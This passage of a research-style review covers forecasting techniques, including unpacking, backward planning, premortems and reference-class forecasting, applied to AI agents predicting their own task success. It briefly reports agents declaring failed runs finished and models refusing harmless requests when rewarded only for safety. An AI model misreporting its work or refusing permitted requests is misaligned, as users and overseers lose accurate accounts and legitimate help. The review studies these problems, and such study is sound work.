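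People seldom list either of those steps on their own. When the question instead mentioned showering and getting dressed, which people usually do list, the estimates did not differ reliably from those of students who received no list. Naming steps that a forecaster already has in mind may therefore have no effect on the estimate. The experiments show how estimates changed, but not whether they became more accurate, because nobody carried out the tasks.

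Unpacking may also raise estimates without reminding anyone of forgotten work. People tend to overestimate short durations, and if they estimate a short part first, the error can carry over to the whole. Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019), in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, found this pattern when people estimated past durations. They showed 54 students three short videos, then asked how long each one was and how long all three were together. Students who estimated the total first were about 4% too low on average, while those who estimated the separate videos first were about 16% too high. Both groups had just watched the same three videos, so the second group is unlikely to have remembered one that the first group forgot.

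Reviewers disagree about which studies support unpacking. Roy and colleagues list Connolly and Dean's 1997 study of software-writing tasks as one where unpacking helped, but Wiese and colleagues list it as one where it didn't. Roy and colleagues also list Magne Jørgensen's 2004 study of software estimates as finding no effect. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a software study in which adding up estimates of the parts gave higher but less accurate totals than estimating the whole.

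They are more positive about checklists, which remind the forecaster of parts that someone else has identified. In one comparison, time predictions were too low by an average of 10% for projects that used a checklist and 38% for projects that didn't. Better-run projects may also be more likely to use checklists, so this difference does not isolate the effect of checklists.

Unpacking helps most when forecasts are too low and the list adds substantial work the forecaster missed. It helps less when a task has few parts or the parts are easy. Moher (2012), in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, found that unpacking also has less effect on tasks in the distant future, which people imagine more abstractly. Raising forecasts that are already accurate or too high makes them worse.

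### Planning backwards

Wiese and colleagues tested a variant in which people list the steps in reverse order, from the finished task back to the present. In four experiments, backward planners predicted that they would finish closer to the deadline than did people who planned forwards or in any order they liked. Two experiments used imagined tasks and two used people's own projects, but only the last experiment recorded when people finished. In that experiment, 187 people each chose a project due within two weeks, and 125 had finished it and reported back by the follow-up.

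| Planning direction | Predicted finish, in days before the deadline | Actual finish, in days before the deadline | Average optimism, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Forward | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Unspecified | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Backward planning nearly eliminated the average bias. The forward planners also listed their steps, so listing steps was not enough by itself to produce this result.

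It is less clear that the backward planners' forecasts were better. Among people who finished, the backward group predicted a date only 0.2 days later than the unspecified group but finished 0.8 days earlier. The difference in finishing times could be due to chance. The gap in predictions was larger (0.8 days) when the comparison included people who had not finished or did not reply. Individual errors varied about as much in both groups. Predictions tracked actual finishing dates slightly more closely after backward planning, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

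Backward planning had no consistent effect on how many hours of work people expected. In the last experiment, these forecasts were accurate on average: people predicted 17.4 hours and worked 17.3. Wiese and colleagues think that planning backwards draws attention to interruptions and competing commitments rather than to the work itself. An agent working on a single task has few of these, so this part of the method helps it less. Backward planners also listed slightly more steps on average across the four experiments, and planning backwards might help an agent find missing steps too.

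### Durations add, probabilities multiply

Research on unpacking has mostly dealt with time and money, where a forecaster can add up the parts. If the steps of a task happen one after another, the task's expected duration is the sum of the steps' expected durations, even if a delay in one step makes a delay in the next more likely.

Adding up the average times of a task's steps gives the average time for the whole task, but adding up their typical times can give too low a figure. Suppose that each of ten steps takes 10 minutes four times out of five and 40 minutes otherwise. Each step then takes an average of (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 40) = 16 minutes. A forecaster who lists every step and knows its typical time will predict 100 minutes by adding those times up, but the task takes 160 minutes on average.

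If every step of a task is necessary and the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that the whole task succeeds is the product of the chances for the steps. Ten steps at 95% each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, while ten steps at 99% give about 90%. An agent that estimates 99% for each of ten steps when the true chance is 95% is therefore too optimistic by 4 percentage points on each step and by about 30 on the whole task.

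The result also depends on how finely the agent divides the work. If an agent habitually gives each step a 95% chance of success, multiplying those chances gives the task a 77% chance with five steps and a 36% chance with twenty, even if the two lists describe the same work. Smaller steps should get higher ratings, but an agent that rates by habit may not raise them.

Few real tasks meet the conditions for simple multiplication. The table starts with ten steps that each have a 95% chance of success on the first attempt, and shows what happens when one condition changes at a time.

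| Condition | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|
| All steps necessary and independent, with no retries | 60% |
| One retry per step, and the agent notices every failure | 98% |
| One retry per step, and the agent notices half of its failures | 77% |
| A single shared cause is behind every failure | 95% |
| Five more steps, also at 95%, are missing from the list | 46% |

A retry helps only if the agent notices that something has gone wrong. If each attempt at a step has a 5% chance of failing, independent of the other, an agent that always notices a failure and retries once will fail at that step 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. But agents often miss their failures. In Yin and colleagues' tests on altered websites, more than half of the runs that agents declared finished had failed.

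Suppose all ten steps share one cause of failure, which is that the agent misreads the request in 5% of tasks. Each step then has a 95% chance of success, and so does the whole task, because the steps all fail in the same tasks. If instead no two steps ever fail in the same task, the whole task's chance of success drops to 50%. So if the agent doesn't retry steps and the list leaves none out, ten ratings of 95% are compatible with any overall chance of success from 50% to 95%.

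The forecaster can avoid the problem of shared causes by estimating the chance that each step succeeds if all the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplying these estimates gives the right answer whether or not the steps are independent. In the misread-request example, the first step gets 95% and the other nine get 100%, since success at the first step shows that the agent understood the request.

Even then, multiplying the step estimates helps predict which tasks will fail only if those estimates differ between easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent's tasks each have ten steps. In half of the tasks every step is certain to succeed, and in the other half each step has a 90% chance, so those tasks succeed 35% of the time. A forecaster who knows only that steps succeed 95% of the time on average will multiply to get 60%, which is less optimistic than 95% but is the same for both kinds of task.

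### A test of 38 prompts

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the wording of a prompt improves models' forecasts. They wrote 38 prompts and gave each to four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The control prompt asked only for a probability between 0% and 100%. The other 37 added an instruction, such as to reason step by step, repeat the question first, or beware of overconfidence.

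The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics, weather and other public matters. All were settled in December 2024, after the models' training data ended, so they could not have memorised the answers. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance. For each question and model, they subtracted the control prompt's Brier score from each other prompt's score, so a negative difference means a better forecast than with the control prompt. Their main analysis allowed for differences between questions and between models, and they corrected for testing many prompts.

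No prompt produced a statistically significant improvement in that analysis, and two made the forecasts significantly worse. Four of the prompts resemble unpacking because they include instructions to reason in stages or break the problem down.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 13.4 points |
| Chain of Thought (reason step by step) | −0.011 | 17.2 points |
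| Time Decomposition | −0.008 | 16.2 points |
| Event Decomposition | +0.007 | 16.7 points |
| Fermi Estimate (combine rough estimates of the parts) | +0.008 | 17.2 points |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | +0.033 | 17.5 points |

The four unpacking-like prompts made the models more decisive, with forecasts further from 50%, but not reliably more accurate. Two of the four reduced accuracy. Only the last two prompts in the table did significant harm. Bayesian Reasoning also produced the most decisive forecasts of all 38 prompts, so it may have encouraged confidence that the models' knowledge did not justify.

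A simpler analysis, also planned in advance, gave more favorable results, but it ignored that many forecasts concerned the same questions or came from the same model. In that analysis, three prompts were significantly better than the control after correction. They included two prompts about base rates or frequencies, but none of the four unpacking-like prompts. The premortem prompt did not pass the corrected test in either analysis.

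In a second study, the researchers tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added two models that reason before answering, o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined the most promising instructions from the first study, and others came from published research or from the prompt-writing tools of OpenAI and Anthropic. Again, no prompt was significantly better after correction. One was significantly worse, raising the Brier score by 0.023. That prompt, written by experienced human forecasters, asked the model to think of two or three related statements, estimate the odds if each were true, and combine the results. It also breaks a question into parts, in a more elaborate way than the prompts in the first study.

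The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, with standard errors of about 0.005 for individual prompts, so the study could easily have missed an improvement of 0.01. Its results do make a large benefit from these instructions unlikely, at least for these models and questions.

The results are weaker evidence about agents forecasting their own work, because all the questions were about events in the world. One asked whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024. A model answering it has no plan to carry out, and its abilities do not affect the result. Other questions, such as whether a weather station would record a higher temperature a week later, have no obvious steps to list. A software repair does have steps, and the agent can inspect the files before estimating each one. Unpacking might therefore work better for software repairs, but these experiments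 did not test this.

### Agents that already write plans

Many agents list the parts of a task even when they aren't asked for a forecast, and some tests have included this step in forecasting. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, agents divided each repair into stages before predicting its token use, and most of their forecasts were still too low. Listing the stages did not remove the bias. The list may have helped somewhat, but the study had no comparison group that skipped this step.

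The two coding agents that forecast their working time in August 2026 also listed technical steps, and their forecasts were mostly too long. Agents can list the steps of a task and still predict too few tokens or too much time. An agent would not learn how fast it works from more detail about the steps, and if unpacking raised its time forecasts as it raises people's, forecasts that were already too long would become less accurate.

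Forecasts of token use are usually too low, and a better list of a task's parts could help correct them. The experiments by Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that an agent would gain little from rereading its own plan, since the plan contains the parts it has already thought of. A checklist drawn from other agents' completed runs could add parts that plans tend to omit, such as repairing a first fix that breaks something else, or checking that a website has saved a change. The agent would also have to count the tokens it uses to reread its history at every round.

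Step-by-step estimates of the chance of success could be useful even if multiplying them gives an inaccurate overall figure. They show which step the agent considers most doubtful, so it can investigate that step first. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, for example, the agent that was unsure of the dark-mode setting's name would have gained more from looking it up than from lowering its overall estimate by a few points.

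The value of multiplying an agent's step ratings depends on how well it can judge individual steps. Models' stated confidence changes too little with difficulty, and if that is also true of single steps, the product will depend mostly on the number of steps. Forecasts would fall, with longer plans getting lower ones. This could improve discrimination somewhat if longer plans fail more often, but counting the steps would do the same without any ratings. To test whether the ratings add anything, researchers could compare tasks with equally long plans and see whether step-by-step estimates fall further on the tasks the agent later fails.

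## Premortems and the search for failure

In a premortem, people imagine before carrying out a plan that it has already failed, and explain why. This helps them find ways the plan could go wrong, whereas unpacking a task helps them see what work it involves. Premortems tend to lower people's confidence, but there is little evidence that they make forecasts more accurate. Prompting AI agents to look for possible failures has improved their plans more clearly than their forecasts.

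### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007:

1. The team hears the whole plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason at a time until the group has a full list.
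5. After the meeting, the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

In one premortem session at a large company, an executive imagined that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest faded when the chief executive retired.

The Uncertainty Project, a website about decision making, publishes a version of the premortem in which nobody may object while people read out their reasons for the imagined failure. Putting probabilities on the outcomes is optional, so a premortem can end with a list of problems and a better plan without anyone making a forecast.

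The procedure also makes it easier to speak up. McDermott (2023) recalls a 2022 class where Klein gave participants time to read the agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed something odd about the order of events. Once the leader has declared the plan a failure, pointing out a flaw no longer seems disloyal. An agent working alone has no colleagues to offend, so it doesn't need this part of the method. In a group of agents, having each one write its reasons separately could still keep them from copying one another.

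### More reasons

A premortem can produce more reasons why a plan might fail, reduced confidence in the plan, or better forecasts, and any of these can happen without the others. The evidence is stronger for the first two than for better forecasts.

Klein based the method on a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. In *The premortem*, Collins quotes Klein's claim that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". This overstates the finding, because the participants explained imaginary events, so the researchers could count and classify their reasons but not check whether any were correct.

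Telling people that an event has happened presents it as both past and certain. Mitchell and colleagues varied the two separately and found that people gave fuller explanations for an event they took to be certain, whether it lay in the past or the future. In its guide to premortems, the software company I Done This similarly recommends imagining that things did go wrong instead of asking what might go wrong.

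If this carries over to agents, "this attempt will certainly fail; explain why" should work as well as "this attempt has failed". But either prompt gives the model false information about the outcome. If the model then estimates a low chance of success, it may just be repeating the prompt. Telling the model in a later prompt that the failure was imaginary, and only then asking for an estimate, could reduce this risk.

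### Lower confidence

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) compared the premortem with other ways of judging a plan. According to Collins, 178 university students each used one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The students then suggested solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

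Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment cannot show whether the lower confidence was more accurate. Confidence may have recovered because the solutions improved the plan, or because the students felt reassured by having an answer to each problem they had listed.

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022), in *Problems with Premortems*, tested the method on people's own predictions and goals. They ran three main studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. The tasks were predicting basketball playoffs, predicting fantasy football results, meeting a health goal and solving anagrams. Some participants imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Others did a "preparade", imagining a good outcome and explaining it. Depending on the study, a third group imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise.

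People were less confident after a premortem, especially compared with those who had done a preparade. Part of that gap may be because the preparade raised confidence. The premortem also led people to blame more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. When participants could improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction, the groups did not differ in how much they did to improve them.

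People in earlier studies treated their past delays as one-offs, and a premortem seems to let people make excuses in advance. Someone who expects to fail because of bad luck has a reason to be less confident but nothing to fix. A prompt could avoid this by asking an agent only for causes of failure that it can check or change, but the forecast would then leave out some real causes, such as a website going down.

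### Forecasts that do not improve

In 2000, Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues published five experiments on pessimistic scenarios. In the first three, people described how a task might go badly, with or without also describing an optimistic scenario, and predicted when they would finish. Describing a pessimistic scenario changed neither the predictions nor their accuracy, and people rated the pessimistic scenarios as less plausible than the optimistic ones.

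In the fourth experiment, optimistic scenarios had more influence on predictions when they were plausible, but pessimistic ones had little influence even then. People do consider pessimistic scenarios when predicting for someone else, so they may have ignored them for their own tasks because they did not want them to be true.

This may help explain why the premortem worked on the flu plan, since the students were judging someone else's plan. The exercises also differ in that a pessimistic scenario describes what might happen, usually that the task is finished late, whereas a premortem starts by assuming that the plan has definitely failed.

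Listing more risks can make people more optimistic. In four experiments that Magne Jørgensen published in 2010, software professionals who put more effort into identifying risks gave more optimistic estimates of the work required, or were more confident of success, than those who put in less. He suggested several possible reasons. Naming a risk may make it feel under control. People who have to list many risks may struggle to think of more and conclude that few are left. The last risks they list also tend to be minor, which may make the whole project seem safer.

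The second explanation probably does not apply to language models, which can easily list twenty risks if prompted to. For the same reason, the length of a model's list is weak evidence of how risky the task is.

### A hostile review of finished work

A premortem takes place before the work, when there is only a plan to examine. In the 38-prompt study, a premortem prompt did not reliably improve models' forecasts of public events. Kaddour and colleagues instead tested a hostile review of a finished patch. They gave the reviewer code to inspect and did not tell it that the patch had failed.

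The standard prompt only asks how likely the patch is to be correct, while the bug-finding prompt tells the agent to look for problems, such as unusual inputs that the code would handle wrongly. The agent explores the project, reports any flaws it finds, and then gives its estimate. The table shows how the results changed when the bug-finding prompt replaced the standard one. The last two columns give the average drop in confidence, in percentage points.

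| Model | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Drop on patches that worked | Drop on patches that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 11 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.55 → 0.40 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 5 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.34 → 0.20 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 8 | 16 |

All three models became better calibrated. Across the models, the share of failed patches that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%.

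For GPT, the bug-finding prompt lowered confidence by almost the same amount on good and bad patches. AUROC did not improve, so searching for bugs did not help GPT tell which patches would fail. Applying a standard recalibration formula to the ordinary reviews reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-finding. Kaddour and colleagues do not mention testing the formula on tasks they had not used to fit it, so 0.01 is probably too low.

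Claude and Gemini lost more confidence in the patches that failed than in those that passed, so for them the search may have found real information. But with only 100 tasks, neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini). The 95% confidence interval for Claude's AUROC ran from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.76.

The Brier scores also improved, but they were still poor. Claude's fell from 0.36 to 0.26. Someone who knew only that 27% of its patches worked, and forecast 27% for every one, would have scored 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.20. Forecasting each model's own success rate for every patch would also have beaten the bug-finding reviews for GPT (0.23 against 0.31) and Gemini (0.17 against 0.51).

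Combining two ordinary estimates can provide some of the same caution. When Kaddour and colleagues took the lower of the estimates made before and after the work, ECE fell to 0.31 for Claude and 0.32 for GPT, which for GPT was nearly as good as the hostile review. Taking the higher estimate instead ranked the tasks best for both models (AUROC of 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude) but gave the worst calibration.

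The hostile reviews also averaged 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 each, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for ordinary reviews. There was no friendly review of the same length, so some of the improvement may have come from reading more code rather than from looking for faults.

In one case, a patch for the book catalogue OpenLibrary added an identifier to the list of fields the program requests. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further, found that another function would leave the identifier out of the result, and estimated 25%. The patch failed. In another case, the ordinary reviewer estimated a 92% chance of success for a patch that failed, and the bug-finding reviewer mentioned only "minor concerns" and estimated 85%.

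### Improving a plan before acting on it

An agent can also use an imagined failure to change its plan. A better plan reduces overconfidence by raising the success rate, even if the forecast stays the same.

Success rates rose in tests of *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a system that reviews an agent's plan before the agent acts. The researchers first collected examples of failure by having an agent attempt each practice question three times and keeping the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. A model compared the successful and failed attempts to identify which errors better planning could have prevented. The researchers then reduced the results to three general errors: failing to check every condition in the question, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading sources too superficially.

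During a new task, a reviewer compares the plan with these errors and revises it if necessary. The agent can also request a new plan when it gets stuck, which the reviewer checks too. The researchers tested the system with GPT-4.1 on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require web searches and several steps of reasoning.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Basic agent | 46.1% |
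| Basic agent that reviews its work afterwards (either of two methods) | 49.7% |
| PreFlect without the recorded errors | 50.3% |
| PreFlect without new plans during the task | 51.5% |
| Full PreFlect | 58.2% |

Without the recorded errors, PreFlect solved only one more task than the methods that review work afterwards. A general instruction to look for trouble therefore seems to have helped little, and examples of agents' past failures seem to have helped more. The full system cost about 18% more to run than the basic agent. Each version attempted each task once, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

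In one task, the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a website that no longer existed. After 14 fruitless steps, it planned to retrieve a picture of the site from a web archive. The reviewer pointed out that the agent's page-reading tool could not retrieve images and suggested reading the archived page's text instead. The text led to a glossary with the answer.

Looking ahead may be especially useful when an agent's mistakes don't produce an error message. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies such mistakes in a simulated kitchen. A robot that slices raw chicken and then prepares salad on the same board can carry out every step, but the meal is unsafe. Washing the board afterwards would not help, because the bacteria are already on the salad.

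Six models wrote plans for 100 cooking tasks, and a simulator checked the plans for obvious and hidden failures. In the "review" condition, the model wrote a plan and then corrected it using a checklist. In the "foresight" condition, before adding each action to the plan, the model predicted its effects, looked for hazards, and changed the action if necessary.

| Model | Failures per plan: no check | Review | Foresight | Plans with hidden failures: no check | Review | Foresight |
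|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.86 | 1.62 | 0.81 | 56% | 14% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 0.84 | 29% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.47 | 3.01 | 1.45 | 32% | 29% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.54 | 7.10 | 2.89 | 48% | 42% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.53 | 6.76 | 5.30 | 52% | 46% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 6.15 | 5.72 | 5.44 | 46% | 39% | 37% |

Foresight produced the fewest failures per plan for every model. But for GPT-5.4 and Claude, slightly fewer plans contained hidden failures after a review than after foresight, so checking the finished plan still has some value.

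Lu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the foresight prompt separately on GPT-5.4. Predicting the effects of each action cut obvious failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but did not reduce hidden ones. Looking for hazards cut hidden failures from 1.11 to 0.55 per plan but barely affected obvious ones. Feedback from the simulator did not replace looking for hazards. When GPT-5.4 acted one step at a time and saw the result of each action, obvious failures almost disappeared, but hidden failures rose to 1.98 per plan.

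*InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to prevent harm. In its method, called "premortem reasoning", a model lists the harms its answer could cause, works out their consequences, and then writes an answer that avoids them. The researchers tested this on harmful requests in law, medicine and finance, with other models rating the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. The average rating for three open models fell from 3.22 to 2.19 with this prompt, compared with 2.62 for a prompt that simply told the models to be safe. As in PreFlect, specific failures seem to have been more useful than a general warning. But the test measured the safety of answers, not whether the models could predict their own success.

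### Real flaws and invented ones

A model that has to find failures will usually list some, whether or not they are real. The hostile reviews of software patches lowered confidence in working patches by 5 to 11 points, so some of the doubts were misplaced, at least as far as the tests could show. (A patch can pass its tests and still contain a real bug.)

Acting on a false alarm can make a plan worse. In the simulated kitchen, reviewing a finished plan increased the number of failures per plan for Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. Lu and colleagues suggest that weaker models cannot criticise their own plans reliably. The foresight prompt may have been easier for them because it covered one action at a time.

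Even sensible reasons for failure may not be the ones that matter. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether a model can predict cruxes, which they define as questions that divide a model's separate forecasts of the same event and whose answers could change the conclusion. They collected about 30 forecasts for each of 15 public events from a small GPT model, then had another model extract the cruxes by comparing pairs of forecasts.

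A stronger model, which had not seen the forecasts, then had to predict the cruxes. It used eleven prompts, including a premortem. In the premortem, the model was told to imagine that the consensus forecast had been badly wrong, first too high and then too low, and to work out which facts the forecasters had missed.

The researchers grouped questions with the same meaning, and 39.9% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes. When they shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual" at random, the figure was 70.9%. The predictions therefore matched the actual disagreements less often than a random split of the same questions would have. The researchers scored all eleven prompts together, so the result does not show how well the premortem did by itself.

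The model making the predictions did not have the web searches behind the forecasts, which may explain part of the gap. But the gap was similar for 59 basketball games, where the model had the same scouting reports as the forecaster (13.4% against 39.2% after shuffling).

The predicted cruxes could be relevant but less specific than those in the actual forecasts. For a question about whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, the model's crux was whether the company would keep enough cash, while the cruxes in the actual forecasts referred to a rival airline's bankruptcy and a numerical score of Frontier's financial health. Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally, so some of those the model missed may have mattered little. An agent's premortem could also be too general, listing reasons for failure that apply to almost any task and missing the one that will make this task fail.

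The cost of false alarms also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of bad patches and 50% of good ones:

| Out of 100 patches | Bad patches flagged | Good patches flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 work, 70 fail | 56 | 15 | 79% |
| 90 work, 10 fail | 8 | 45 | 15% |

Most of the reviewer's flags point to a real failure when the agent is weaker, but most are false alarms when it is stronger. Rejecting every flagged patch from the stronger agent would discard half of its good patches to catch eight bad ones. A prompt that helps with today's failures may therefore need replacing when the agent improves. A general push towards pessimism would also worsen forecasts from a model that already underrates its work.

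PreFlect can tolerate more false alarms because it revises flagged plans instead of rejecting them. Its reviewer found serious faults in 74% of plans, although the basic agent solved 46% of the tasks without review. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one task can involve several plans, but some flagged plans would probably have worked. If the revision only adds a check that the answer meets every condition, a false alarm does little more than use some extra tokens.

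For a model answering people's questions, the drawback is refusing harmless requests. Kim and colleagues based the training reward only on how safe the answer looked, so a model could earn it by refusing too often. They therefore also tried subtracting 0.3 from the reward, which otherwise ran from 0 to 1, whenever the model refused a request that a separate judge considered safe.

A coding agent can often test a suspected bug. A reviewer who has to write a short test that makes the patch fail usually won't be able to if the bug is imaginary. The test could still be wrong about what the program should do. Some real bugs are also hard to reproduce, so a failed attempt should only partly restore confidence in the patch.

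## Reference classes and the outside view

The outside view bases a forecast on the results of similar tasks, rather than on the details of the task at hand as unpacking and premortems do. The forecaster therefore does not need to know what the plan leaves out or how it might fail. Governments use this method to correct budgets for railways and roads. An agent can use it too, whatever the cause of its optimism, provided someone has kept a record of similar tasks.

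### Kahneman and Tversky's correction

In their 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky set out a correction in five steps, using the example of an editor who predicts how many copies a book will sell:

1. Choose a reference class, such as other books of the same type.
2. Find out how outcomes vary in that class. Suppose its books sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. Suppose the editor expects 12,000.
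4. Judge predictability, meaning how well such estimates distinguish high outcomes from low ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + predictability × (intuitive estimate − class average)

The editor can judge predictability by estimating how often she would correctly pick the better seller from two manuscripts. If she would be right 80% of the time and wrong 20%, Kahneman and Tversky set predictability at 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

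If the editor could only guess, predictability would be zero and she should forecast the class average. The formula also raises unusually low estimates, so a book she expected to sell 1,000 copies would get a corrected forecast of 2,200.

### Uplifts for public projects

Bent Flyvbjerg adapted the idea for large public projects under the name reference class forecasting. *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020) describes three steps: choose a class of past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. To set a budget, the planner looks at how far past projects overran, decides what risk of overrun is acceptable, and uses both to find the percentage to add to the estimate, called the uplift.

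The UK Department for Transport published guidance on this in 2004, with uplifts that Flyvbjerg had worked out with the consultancy COWI.

| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk of overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |

The uplift does not account for how predictable a project is. Every rail project with the same accepted risk of overrun gets the same percentage, however careful its planners were, so the uplift does not show which ones will overrun most.

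A review of Edinburgh's planned tram line 2 applied the guidance in October 2004. The promoters expected a cost of £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. The rail uplifts raised this to £357 million for a 50% risk of overrun and £400 million for a 20% risk. The reviewers warned that even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts assumed a project ready to build and this one was at an earlier stage. The tram opened three years late, in 2014, at a cost of £628 million in 2004 prices. This result alone does not discredit the method, since one project in five should exceed a budget set at a 20% risk. But the reviewers' warning shows why it matters to compare projects at the same stage.

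Denmark introduced standard surcharges of 50% on early estimates and 30% on later ones. In 2005, the American Planning Association recommended using reference class forecasting in addition to traditional methods.

Evaluations of reference class forecasting have reached different conclusions. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used data from real projects to compare it with two common methods, one that simulates a project many times from assumed ranges for its parts and one that extrapolates from progress so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate of the three for both cost and time. But Themsen (2019) studied cost estimation for public megaprojects in Denmark and found reference class forecasting inaccurate in practice.

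The share of projects that stay within budget is a poor test of the method, because adding 50% to every budget reduces overruns even if the projects cost as much as before. A larger budget may also encourage people to spend more. And a planner who wants approval can lower the initial estimate to offset the increase.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) question the evidence that planners systematically underestimate costs, and argue that costs often rise because a project changes after its early estimate. An uplift could still predict the final cost of such projects, but the overrun would not be a forecasting error in the usual sense. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) show that selecting projects with low estimates is enough to produce overruns. An uplift based on completed projects would then suit the projects that win approval but be too large for the full list of candidates.

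### Giving people their own record

Friesdorf tested the method on personal projects in six studies with 1,747 participants. In the first two, participants reported how late they usually finished compared with their own predictions. Reporting this did not make their next predictions later, much as recalling past assignments had not helped the students in the tutorial experiment.

The other four studies used a more structured procedure. Participants listed several similar projects and recalled how many days before or after the predicted date they had finished each one. In some versions, they also saw the average and instructions for using it. The procedure reduced optimism in three of the four studies. In the fourth, a software error had deleted some of the predictions.

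The last study followed 273 American adults until after their deadlines. On average, those who had used the procedure finished 0.42 days earlier than they had predicted, while the others finished 0.44 days later. About 72% of the first group finished by their predicted date, compared with 61% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Nothing suggests that the predictions became better at distinguishing early finishers from late ones. The correlation between predicted and actual finishing times was between 0.33 and 0.50 in five of the study's six groups, and 0.09 in the sixth, which used the full procedure, including the average. With about 45 people per group, that gap may be due to chance. Friesdorf thinks people may simply have crudely shifted their predictions later.

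The participants relied on memory for their records of past projects, which may be part of the problem. Those who listed past projects before predicting remembered finishing half a day late on average, while those who listed them afterwards remembered finishing slightly early, a difference that would not have appeared in a log file.

### Correcting an agent's chance of success

Suppose an agent estimates a 90% chance of success on a task, similar tasks succeed 35% of the time, and predictability is 0.2. The corrected estimate is

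0.35 + 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.35) = 0.46

or 46%. The predictability figure can come from the agent's past forecasts. Picking the better seller from two manuscripts is much like ranking a success-failure pair, which is what AUROC measures, so an AUROC of 0.6 gives a predictability of 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64 before starting work, or predictabilities of about 0.06 to 0.28, so their corrected forecasts should stay close to the class average.

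Even 46% is probably too high if the agent is optimistic about everything. Suppose it gives tasks of this kind 75% on average. A forecast of 75% then carries no sign that a task is easier than usual, so the right figure is 35%, but the formula gives 43%. The formula removes most of the general optimism and leaves a fifth of it. Comparing the forecast with the agent's own average removes the rest:

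0.35 + 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.75) = 0.38

This version requires a record of the agent's forecasts as well as its results.

Within one class, the correction keeps the forecasts in the same order, so AUROC does not change. It can improve discrimination only when tasks come from classes with different success rates. Suppose an agent forecasts 80% for every task, but half the tasks are from a class with a 70% success rate and half from a class with a 20% success rate. Replacing its forecasts with 70% and 20% raises AUROC from 0.5 to 0.75, using no information about each task except its class. If only the overall success rate of 45% is known, every task gets the same forecast and AUROC stays at 0.5.

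### Which tasks count as similar

Any task belongs to many classes, and their averages may differ. Someone forecasting how long a psychology textbook will take could look at all books, all textbooks or only psychology textbooks. Choosing among them is the reference class problem. Flyvbjerg's advice is to choose a class large enough for reliable statistics but narrow enough for real comparison, and these aims conflict. Suppose an agent has to fix a memory leak in a program written in the language Rust:

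| Class | Past tasks | Succeeded | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
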